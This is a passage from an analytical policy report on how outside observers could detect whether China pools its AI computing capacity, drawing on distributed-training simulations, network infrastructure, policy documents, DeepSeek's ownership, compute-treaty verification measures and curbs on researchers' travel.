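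Rahman built a simulator that estimates the losses. Waiting longer between exchanges wastes fairly little computing. The simulator models the fraction of computing that remains useful as 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters and lower for larger ones. Exchanging every hundred steps would therefore waste about 10% at that size. Averaging many copies of the model usually wastes much more. With very small sites on 100 Mbit/s connections, efficiency fell from 80% with two sites to 37% with 34 and 15% with 625.

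A Chinese state project would have fewer, larger sites and much better connections. Rahman's simulation closest to case B's 20 sites had 16 sites with 1 Gbit/s each and kept 82% of a single cluster's efficiency. A project with that loss would need about 22% more computing, which is not far from the 30% that Scher and Thiergart assumed. The comparison is loose because Rahman's sites had only 16 chips each, and the simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies.

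*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it remains unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Runs across linked Chinese sites may already be somewhat harder to detect, because the state controls the telecom carriers and could use fast links instead of waiting for low-communication methods to mature. Rahman mentions an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov which found that a network of 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in all and joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, was technically feasible.

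### What an outsider could observe

Information about cable routes and optical equipment is partly public, because carriers announce new routes and invite bids for equipment. But a modern pair of fibres can carry tens of terabits per second, so even the 1.6 Tbit/s in the example would use only a small part of one cable's capacity. Operators can also increase the capacity of an existing cable by replacing the equipment at its ends. The absence of a new cable between two sites is therefore only weak evidence that they could not train together.

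The volume and rhythm of traffic would be much better evidence. The carriers can measure them easily, but independent analysts have no access at all. A foreign intelligence service would have to intercept a line inside China or break into the network equipment, since traffic between, say, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would not normally leave the country.

Frequent exchanges would look fairly distinctive to a service with access. Twenty sites would each send 2 TB every ten seconds, all at the same moments, for months. Few businesses need to send data this way. This traffic between sites with different owners would be strong evidence that they were training one model, though a private company renting space at all of them would produce the same traffic.

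At 16 Gbit/s the pattern would be much easier to miss. China's FAST radio telescope in Guizhou produces around 100 TB of data a day, or about 9 Gbit/s if sent continuously, so one training site's traffic would be roughly twice the telescope's. At 110 Mbit/s the exchanges would be a tiny part of any large data centre's traffic.

Newer training methods also make it less likely that a failure at one site would cause power use to dip at the others. Google's decoupled method lets each group of chips carry on without the others, while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, 16 independent groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop broken machines and continue. Google's physical tests used only thousands of chips, so the method is unproven at full scale.

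Rahman notes that operators now encrypt the vast majority of internet traffic, which leaves only its volume and routing to analyse, and that an evader can change both. Rahman rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as "very low" against both states and private evaders. That rating applies to small sites that need less than 40 Mbit/s, so it may understate how well monitoring would work against a state project in a hurry. Such a project would have some reason to exchange data often, but according to Rahman's model it could cut its traffic a hundredfold by giving up about a tenth of its computing power. Heavy synchronised traffic would therefore be good evidence of a linked run, but finding none would do little to rule one out.

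### The Future Network Test Facility

China already has a research network built to carry data reliably between distant sites. Jin Feng's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the Future Network Test Facility passed its national acceptance review in Nanjing on 3 December 2025. The facility covers 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometres of optical transmission lines. It is primarily a place to test networks, and can run 128 different networks and 4,096 experiments at once, although Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) describes it as a "giant distributed AI computing pool".

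In a widely reported demonstration, engineers moved 72 TB of data from the FAST telescope's research centre in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) says the same transfer would have taken 699 days on the traditional internet. These times imply speeds of 100 Gbit/s and less than 10 Mbit/s respectively. The slower speed is below that of most home connections, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

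In a second, more useful measurement, the engineers set up two 50 Gbit/s channels, one with reserved capacity and one without. When they added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its full speed, while the ordinary one dropped from about 42 Gbit/s to less than 1 Gbit/s. (A 50 Gbit/s channel would need more than three hours to carry 72 TB, so the headline transfer must have had more capacity. Jin Feng doesn't explain the difference.) Reserved capacity matters for training because lost data severely slows long-distance connections. Liu Yunjie, who heads the project, says that losing more than 1% of data packets on a traditional network brings transmission almost to a halt (Ginger River Review's translation).

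The claims about AI training also come from Liu, who told *Science and Technology Daily* that a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class needs more than 500,000 rounds of training across sites, and that each round takes about 16 seconds on the network. At that rate, 500,000 rounds take roughly 93 days. Without reserved capacity, and with competing traffic, each round takes over 20 seconds longer, which would add nearly four months.

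Liu's 98% figure compares computing power pooled across 2,000 kilometres with a single data centre of the same total size. The article doesn't give the number of chips or sites, the data rate or the training method behind it. Xinhua repeats the 16-second figure but leaves out the 98%. Two small clusters with ample bandwidth between them might well reach 98%, which would tell an analyst little about a run on 100,000 chips. Training a trillion-parameter model with a full exchange between sites every 16 seconds would need 1 Tbit/s per site, ten times the speed of the telescope transfer. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* calls the network experimental and says its early demonstrations centred on moving data.

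Other Chinese engineers, Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), claim the first production deployment of language-model training across data centres in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. Google had already trained Gemini that way, so their claim is presumably narrower. The paper appeared in a university journal, which suggests that the technique itself is not secret in China.

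### Links that Beijing is building anyway

The test facility is also much older than the current AI race. 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), a page on a Shenzhen government website, records that the State Council listed the facility among 16 major science projects in 2013 and that full construction began in 2020. Nobody planned it for a frontier training run, although such a run could use it.

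The same goes for many of the links carriers are adding under the national computing network. *算力互联互通行动计划*, an official action plan, calls for standard connections between public computing resources across the country by 2028. In China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026), He Baohong, chief engineer at a government telecoms institute, says China is moving from building individual centres to "weaving resources into a nationally connected computing network".

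Some of the new routes would suit distributed training very well. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* describes a direct optical line, about a thousand kilometres long, that Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute, plans to build between Shenzhen and Guizhou. Its fibres have four cores each and more than four times the usual capacity. An engineer on a Guizhou data-centre project, writing in Huanqiu, says his team has opened direct lines to 24 cities and a new cable to Guangzhou. He claims a company could use the cable to send a petabyte (1,000 TB) to Guizhou in a few minutes. Even a ten-minute transfer would require about 13 Tbit/s, eight times what a site in the worked example needs. The claim sounds promotional, but officials clearly expect ordinary customers to move data in bulk.

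Scientific computing is another ordinary reason to link data centres. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that the national supercomputing network gives universities, institutes and small companies access to more than 200,000 graphics processors. Fast connections between those machines would be part of this publicly advertised service.

New links are therefore a weak sign of pooling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new high-capacity line between two computing hubs has a 95% chance of appearing within two years if Beijing is pooling compute and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the line would be almost no evidence of pooling. Links outside the programme's stated purpose would be stronger evidence. The action plan covers public compute, presumably capacity that owners offer to outside users. A fast private line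 between clusters that two rival companies use only for their own models would be hard to explain as part of that plan, and the companies have little commercial reason to want one.

### Catching a distributed run during a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has studied a harder version of case B. Its researchers propose a treaty under which owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor those clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the proposal had a loophole, because a developer could spread a training run over many sites below the limit. The treaty would already forbid this, but if inspectors found one site, its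 operator could deny that it belonged to a network.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, used the simulator to estimate how large a training run such a network could support. The simulated runs exceeded every existing or proposed legal limit on training compute, though their cost rose steeply with their size. Rahman considers that finding robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

MIRI's main remedy is to add a memory threshold to the one for computing power, so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model each site can hold. An evader with less memory per site has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split each copy across sites and lose efficiency to the traffic between them. MIRI says the change forces an evader to run five times as many sites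 and nearly doubles the cost. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

More sites require more purchases, buildings and technicians, and any of the technicians might talk. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites and thinks it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep the network hidden. Rahman's ratings of the individual measures are less encouraging when the evader is a state.

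| Measure | Against a private evader | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limits on bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Whistleblower programmes rate low against states because a foreign government can't easily reach or protect people inside another country. Rahman concludes that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but that the measures combined would make secret training detectable again. The ratings are judgements, and there is no real case to test them against.

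Beijing does not need thousands of tiny sites today, because no treaty limits the size of its data centres. If such a treaty came into force, the 20 large sites of case B would all be on the register, and inspectors could examine the network equipment inside them. Rahman warns that a run that tolerates the loss of some sites would survive a single inspection, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

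## What policy documents and new institutions can show

A written instruction would be the best evidence that Beijing has decided to pool its compute, not just that it could. Chinese officials publish many instructions in a fairly regular order, so analysts track how far an idea has advanced through that sequence.

### From Party statement to budget

Policies usually begin with the Party. Xi Jinping gives a speech, the Politburo holds a study session or the Central Committee adopts a resolution, and the published summary names a priority in general terms. The summary provides no money and sets no deadline, but lower officials learn from it what their superiors are likely to reward.

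China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets priorities to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects specialists' comments on it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes there that five-year plans now offer high-level guidance and long ago stopped being plans in the old sense. Ben Murphy, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The government also issues an annual work report listing its tasks for the next twelve months. A goal that appears in the five-year plan but not in the work report is probably not urgent.

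Ministries write action plans and notices that name the responsible bodies and often a target date. Officials can miss that date with little consequence. Budgets, bond issues and project approvals are firmer commitments because somebody has to account for the money. An analyst who waits for them gets better evidence later, perhaps after construction has started.

The national computing network moved most of the way through this sequence in 2026. After the five-year plan, a "top-level decision" in April made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, city pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The Central Committee and the State Council then issued joint guidelines, which Ginger River Review dates to about 9 October. These carry more weight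 than a ministry's plan because they bind Party committees as well as government offices.

Three ministries have issued a plan for the telecommunications network that also covers computing. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Trung Quốc vẽ lại bản đồ mạng viễn thông đến năm 2030*, an article in the Vietnamese trade press, reports that they signed it on 17 November with the State Council's approval and sent it to provincial governments, ministries and centrally owned companies. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks, Eyes 6G Rollout* (2026) reports that the ministries will help computing providers build clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards "in an orderly manner" and that they want one national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources.

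The 10,000-card threshold is modest, since 52 Chinese centres had passed it by September. The scheduling platform is more relevant to pooling, because its operator would know which machines are busy and might be able to decide whose work runs first. But the ministries present all this as ordinary infrastructure. In Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*, the industry ministry compares the telecommunications network to a nervous system that supports the other five networks.

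### The $295 billion plan

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Beijing was preparing to spend around $295 billion on data centres over five years, excluding spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. According to its unnamed sources, China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, and at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The state would connect the sites into one network by 2028. The plan was still in early discussions and its details could change.

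TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* gives the sum as about 2 trillion yuan, part of a programme of about 7 trillion yuan for all six networks. It says the earlier target date for a nationwide computing network was 2030.

The amount is large for China but small by American standards. Spread evenly, it comes to $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says American technology leaders set aside for AI in 2026. Chinese data centres cost less to build, so the gap in capacity would be narrower than the gap in spending. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that private computing companies had also invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia alone by mid-2026, equivalent to about a tenth of the state's proposed total.

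By December 2026 Beijing had endorsed much of what Bloomberg described. The October guidelines call for an integrated network, the November plan adds the scheduling platform, and the official action plan for linking public compute has the same 2028 deadline. The sum and the 80% share still seem to rest on Bloomberg's sources. Bloomberg expects most of the money to come from government debt, including special bonds that run for more than ten years. If so, bond quotas and the lists of projects they fund would be the first firm confirmation, and the lists might also show which sites the state considers most important.

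### Shared access or one project's claim

The five-year plan's passages on computing are mostly about getting more out of existing machines. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's collection that the network would send work to underused data centres and that the plan also tries to stop local officials from building unneeded ones. American export controls make this worthwhile, since Beijing can reduce waste sooner than it can close the gap in chipmaking. Triolo notes that the plan supports state purchasing and leasing of compute and aims to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. The plan also tells officials to "explore" building ultra-large clusters, the wording that would best fit a frontier project.

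Chinese state media can use the word "pool" to describe the sharing programme rather than a joint training effort. Xinhua writes that a national service platform is expanding "to centrally pool the nation's computing resources". It then reports that the platform's marketplace has over 200 service providers and more than 10,000 business users, so the pooling here is part of the sharing programme.

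The plan Bloomberg described could still make pooling easier later. State carriers already own about a third of China's data-centre capacity and would run most of the new sites. If the carriers also had enough AI chips, Beijing could assemble a large linked project (case B) from their machines without using ByteDance's or Alibaba's. The five-year plan also encourages the state to lease compute, so a lease on an entire private cluster (case C) might look routine. For both reasons, the absence of a seizure order would be only weak evidence against pooling.

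A single project would be distinguishable by a document that gives it a claim to computing capacity ahead of other users. The most direct such document would be a requisition order. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian facilities and equipment once it has declared a mobilisation, and this would presumably cover a data centre. A declared mobilisation would be hard to miss, so a government that wanted secrecy would more likely use a priority rule, instructing the scheduling platform or the carriers to serve one named user before all others. Such a rule need not mention AI training, but every operator would need a copy, and displaced customers would want an explanation.

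A second kind of document would create a central commission with command over laboratories. Beijing constantly sets up coordinating groups, and the Party has had a Central Science and Technology Commission since 2023, so another AI committee would mean little by itself, and an analyst should look at its powers. A body that could appoint the heads of laboratories, assign their chips and cancel their other projects would be running a national effort, even if Beijing officially described its role as coordination. Beijing could also give those powers to the existing commission without announcing it.

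The third sign would be a merger of competing research teams under one director and one budget. Companies and state laboratories already work together. Baidu and the state-run Pengcheng Laboratory jointly launched a language model with 260 billion parameters in 2021, but remained separate organisations. A merger would probably show up first in company registrations, job advertisements and researchers' careers.

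The policy documents published in 2026 tend to count against all three. Murphy notes that the five-year plan promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical routes, partners and spending in state-funded projects. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in the same collection that the state rewards firms for moving in the direction it wants rather than telling them to build specific models. One example is a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids.

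### Whether Beijing is aiming at AGI

Analysts who expect a national project often infer it from the central government's aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest version of this case, tracing the idea of AGI through eight years of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan mentions general AI among its research topics. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI, and in 2023 the city issued measures that combined "exploring new paths toward AGI" with pooling compute across several clouds. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which set targets for spreading AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035.

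The Jamestown Foundation concludes that frontier research and wide use form one strategy. On this view, a government can promote AI in factories and still be interested in AGI. This also explains why officials would keep investing in large models that earn little.

The documents support the conclusion less firmly than the summary suggests, partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. It can mean AGI in the American sense or AI that isn't limited to one task. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, prefers to translate it as "general-purpose". In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models", where "general" evidently means unspecialised. The Jamestown Foundation counts this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term.

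The local programmes are also ambiguous because they may serve local economic goals. The Asia Society reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so a city that names a contest after general AI, as Ulanqab did in 2023, may mainly want to attract companies.

The plan published after the Jamestown Foundation made its case was cautious about AGI. Costigan notes that it encourages only the "exploration of development pathways" toward general-purpose AI, and that the 2026 work report doesn't mention the subject. She thinks officials have a long-term interest in AGI but don't want to stake everything on it. The Asia Society found much the same attitude in Chinese laboratories, where people define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one goal among several. ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate between a believer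 and a sceptic, and thought the sceptic had the stronger case on government policy. It found no moonshot project or centralised push.

On present evidence, the sceptics seem closer to the truth about urgency, though the Jamestown Foundation is right that the interest is real and official. But their dispute has less bearing on pooling than either side tends to assume. The strategy the Jamestown Foundation describes is spread across many institutes, companies and provinces, and it could continue for years without any of them giving up their chips. Beijing might also pool compute for a cyber or military model without believing in AGI at all.

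### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

The Asia Society also reports that DeepSeek is "now partially state-owned" and that investors expect the state to underwrite its long-term success. If the state were buying control of the country's best-known laboratory, that would be a step toward a national project. The company's two funding rounds in 2026 make it possible to check whether the state is buying control.

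The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested about $150 million in DeepSeek's first funding round, in June. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* relays a Reuters report that the fund was the only new investor to keep voting rights and the freedom to sell at any time. The others had to commit their money for five years, without voting rights, to a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund's share was about 0.3% at a valuation of over $50 billion.

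State investors took a larger part in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says the round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, and *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that company records show China Mobile and China Telecom joined. Press accounts put the state's share of the money at 27%, though DeepSeek has not commented on the details. All the investors in this round hold their stakes through a second partnership. That partnership owns 17.265% of the company and its investors again have no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

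State investors in the second round therefore own about 4.7% of DeepSeek (27% of 17.265%). The national fund's stake, diluted by the new shares, adds about 0.25%. The total is roughly 5%, or somewhat more if the first partnership also contains state money. Liang holds 67.4%, down from 81.65% in June, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He also controls both partnerships.

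"Partially state-owned" is accurate, but only the quarter-percent stake carries votes. China Mobile's stake works out to about 1.3%, less than Tencent gained in the same round. A small stake can still matter if it comes with a board seat, as the technology crackdown showed, so a seat for the national fund would be worth noticing. The carriers' investment may also help DeepSeek get computing capacity from them. That would give DeepSeek a commercial advantage and Beijing a convenient starting point if it ever chose DeepSeek to lead a national effort.

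DeepSeek's plans for a stock-market listing are evidence against a pooled national effort that includes the company. 刘 cites market reports that it intends to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in Shanghai in 2027. It would then have to disclose its large customers, main suppliers and dealings with shareholders. Beijing would have little reason to allow that if it were about to move the laboratory into a secret project. The share register alone is unlikely to show whether DeepSeek is part of a national effort, because the state can direct a company it doesn't own through regulators, the Party or restrictions on its researchers' travel.

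### CSET's watchboard

Following all these documents by hand is slow, and most are in Chinese. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the United States build a permanent system to track them, and CSET made a prototype. The system, called a watchboard, is modeled on the warning systems that intelligence agencies use. Analysts decide in advance which events would matter, search for them continually and update a shared database, so that departures from the norm stand out.

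The database starts with about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. CSET's researchers chose them by professional standing, achievements, published research and declared aims. They recorded the people, institutions and projects involved, and drew up indicators and Chinese keyword lists for finding new material. The entry on Baidu, for example, includes a 2017 announcement by a Baidu-led national laboratory that it would build a research platform for general AI. It also includes the company's joint model with Pengcheng Laboratory.

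The same entry shows that the method is good at finding connections between organisations that each describe themselves openly. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), from the same team, uses government notices, institute websites and local newspapers to trace how a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a group from Peking University put AI into Wuhan's companies and built a "social simulator", a virtual society meant to help officials manage the real one. Hannas and colleagues say the project received almost no attention outside China, although the institutions involved had described it in public.

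Some analysts consider the Wuhan project a possible springboard to AGI, but the city's computing capacity is a reason for caution. Its AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024, equal to about 400 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, and was serving some 300 companies. All the computing centres in Wuhan together were expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or roughly 30,000 H100s, which would be small for a frontier training run even if one project could use all of them. A monitoring system that records only stated ambitions would rank Wuhan very high. Also recording computing capacity and the number of outside users would correct for that.

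The watchboard would also need different indicators to detect pooling. CSET designed it to follow research toward general AI, so it should be good at detecting a new institute or a merger of teams. It would be less likely to detect a carrier's instruction to prioritize one customer, because that document need not mention research. Tenders and job advertisements could fill some of the gap. Hannas and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they might have overlooked an important development "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". In 2025, they wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI.

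### What a secret programme leaves on paper

A secret programme also needs written orders so that ministries, provinces and suppliers know what to do, but the government can classify them. Whether they stay secret depends partly on how many people must read them. Bloomberg's sources described the $295 billion plan while it was still in early discussion. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials had met major technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most capable models. Yet laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that month that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Asia Society contributor Alvin Wang Graylin could not tell whether the leaders had not been informed, whether officials disagreed among themselves or whether the proposed restriction was narrower than it sounded. Outsiders can learn from such leaks that a policy is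 being considered well before it is settled, but still not know what it contains.

China's first atomic bomb programme is a precedent for keeping a national project's central documents secret. In November 1962 the Party created a special commission of fifteen senior officials, led by Premier Zhou Enlai, to direct the work across ministries, provinces and the army. Similar authority over other organisations would be a sign of a national AI project. But Beijing did not announce the commission, and outsiders learned most of its history from accounts published in the 1980s.

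American intelligence followed China's nuclear weapons programme mainly through photographs. In an August 1964 estimate, analysts correctly identified a test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang and judged that it could be ready in about two months. But they thought China lacked enough bomb material and, on balance, expected no test until after the end of the year. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

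## What travel curbs, job moves and publication gaps can show

Even if a national project were secret, outsiders could still partly follow the careers of its researchers, who go to conferences, change employers and publish papers. The project would probably disrupt all three activities, and Beijing has been restricting researchers' travel since 2025.

### From advice to approval

In March 2025 the authorities advised leading AI figures not to visit the United States, but did not ban such trips. The reported reasons, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, were worries about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Some engineers at private firms had to report their foreign trips but didn't necessarily need permission.

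According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Chinese government agencies had told a number of start-up founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to seek approval before going abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state companies, but restricting staff at private firms is new.

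In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to some families. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Officials plan to add more people over time. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list, which jobs put someone on it, whether it covers all the families, or how often officials refuse requests.

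A separate set of rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may forbid Chinese citizens to leave the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans on other grounds in the same article last six months to three years. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that this one has no stated length. Officials must normally give the person written reasons, but they need not if doing so might affect national security.

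The approval list is separate from the published rules. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the rules create no general system of exit approval, and say the state can't bar people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. Yet Bloomberg describes a list of people who need approval to leave because of their work, and nobody has accused them of breaking a rule. The list must therefore rest on something else, perhaps the older immigration law, which lets government departments stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security. An analyst who read only the new rules would miss the list, which matters more here.

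China's immigration agency told the state newspaper Global Times that the new rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the rules give Beijing a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn how it uses them only from actual cases. The remit may also grow. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports on an October proposal to tighten control of technology exports in strategic sectors, and a longer list of export offences would add grounds for a travel ban.

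### The Manus affair

Manus makes AI agents, programs that browse the web and write reports for users. Its founders started the parent company in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In July 2025, Manus announced that it had moved to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and would close Manus's remaining operations in China.

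Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and in March the authorities stopped two co-founders from leaving the country. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely does this to people it may investigate. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Beijing had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the deal in a one-line statement. By then Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that Beijing mainly wanted to deter similar sales and gain leverage before a Xi-Trump summit.

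By September the founders were running Manus again, still from Singapore and with customers around the world. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) calls the company an "independent agent lab". Its future shareholders were undecided, but Tencent might become a leading one. It is unclear whether the two founders may travel again.

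The outcome fits a government that wants to keep technology and talent out of American hands. The founders were in China and under investigation, so Beijing had a good opportunity to move them and their engineers into a Chinese laboratory if it was collecting staff for a national project. Press accounts give no sign that it tried. Manus is an imperfect test, though, because it is known for agents rather than for training frontier models, and a national project might not have wanted its people.

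### Guarding technology or mobilising staff

Bloomberg's sources described preventing leaks as a main goal of policy, though they did not think the travel list was necessarily connected with Manus. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, finds it unsurprising that China wants to stop people from leaving, since American companies offer salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In the same article, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University suggests that Beijing may be trying to consolidate and protect its capabilities while speeding up work in strategic areas.

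Shafiabady's explanation is closer to mobilisation, though a country can consolidate its capabilities without putting them into one project. A state would want to control its researchers' travel whether it meant to guard them or mobilise them, so the existence of a list does little to show which it intends.

The way the curbs spread fits guarding somewhat better than preparation for a joint project. They widened in steps over eighteen months, and the people on the list seem to have stayed in their jobs. Such preparation would more likely produce a burst of restrictions on people whose skills fit together, such as specialists in running very large clusters at four or five rival firms in the same month. An analyst could therefore learn far more from a leaked list of names and dates than from knowing that a list exists.

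The evidence of mobilisation would be stronger if senior researchers from rival companies then moved to one city, disappeared from their employers' websites without turning up elsewhere, or joined a new state body. These changes would be hard to explain by commercial motives. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, involved similar changes. It moved physicists from competing universities to a new laboratory at Los Alamos, where their only public address was a post office box in Santa Fe.

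### Fewer chances to meet a source

An insider could say whether Beijing has decided to pool its compute, which photographs cannot show. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills the world with convincing false information. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, an officer who recruits and meets agents. He thinks many potential sources in AI feel conflicted about their work, and that some would respond better to an appeal about the dangers of AI than to one about beating China.

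The difficulty is meeting human sources safely. Mulligan explains that an officer can't meet an agent anywhere a camera will record it, and that AI now lets security services search old footage for suspicious patterns. A Chinese engineer would run a much smaller risk meeting an officer at a conference in Singapore than at a café in Beijing. The travel curbs prevent many of those trips, and they apply to the people who would know most.

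The rule about families probably matters too, because an engineer whose spouse and children need permission to travel can't easily take them abroad and then talk openly. Foreign contacts may also have become more dangerous for engineers inside China. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* cites a 2023 Reuters report that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter limits on private trips and closer scrutiny of their foreign links. If officials treat private AI staff the same way, an engineer might have to explain a casual email to a former classmate in California.

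Academics and journalists lose something as well, since much of what they know about Chinese laboratories comes from ordinary conversation at conferences.

The curbs make the absence of insider accounts weaker evidence against a pooled project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have cut the chance of such a project producing a credible insider account abroad within a year from 40% to 20%. A year without an account would then reduce the odds that a project exists by 20%, rather than the 40% it would have before the curbs. Some channels remain open, since people described the curbs to Bloomberg in May and again in September.

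Insider accounts may also become harder to check. Mulligan warns that a swindler can use a language model to invent a plausible career, colleagues and organisation chart, and then sell a steady supply of false reports. An officer would normally test such a person over several meetings, but that would be hard to do with a supposed insider from a secret Chinese project who could never travel.

### Following the people

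Analysts who track researchers usually start with the author lists of technical reports, which can run to hundreds of names. They then look for each name on later papers, patents, company pages, professional networking sites and conference programmes. The Chinese technology press also reports some job moves. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* recounts that his departure was soon public on the social network X and that the news site 36Kr named several colleagues who had left with him.

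Three departures that same spring show how easily this method could produce a false alarm. OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다*, a Korean article, reports that within about three months Lin left Alibaba, Wang Yunhe left Huawei's main AI laboratory, and Gu Quanquan left ByteDance, where he led work on AI for science. Lin and Wang were soon raising money from venture capitalists, and Gu too left to start a business. Lin had resigned the day after learning that Alibaba planned to split up his team. An analyst who expected a national project, and saw only that three leading scientists had left rival companies almost together, might have thought that Beijing had called them up.

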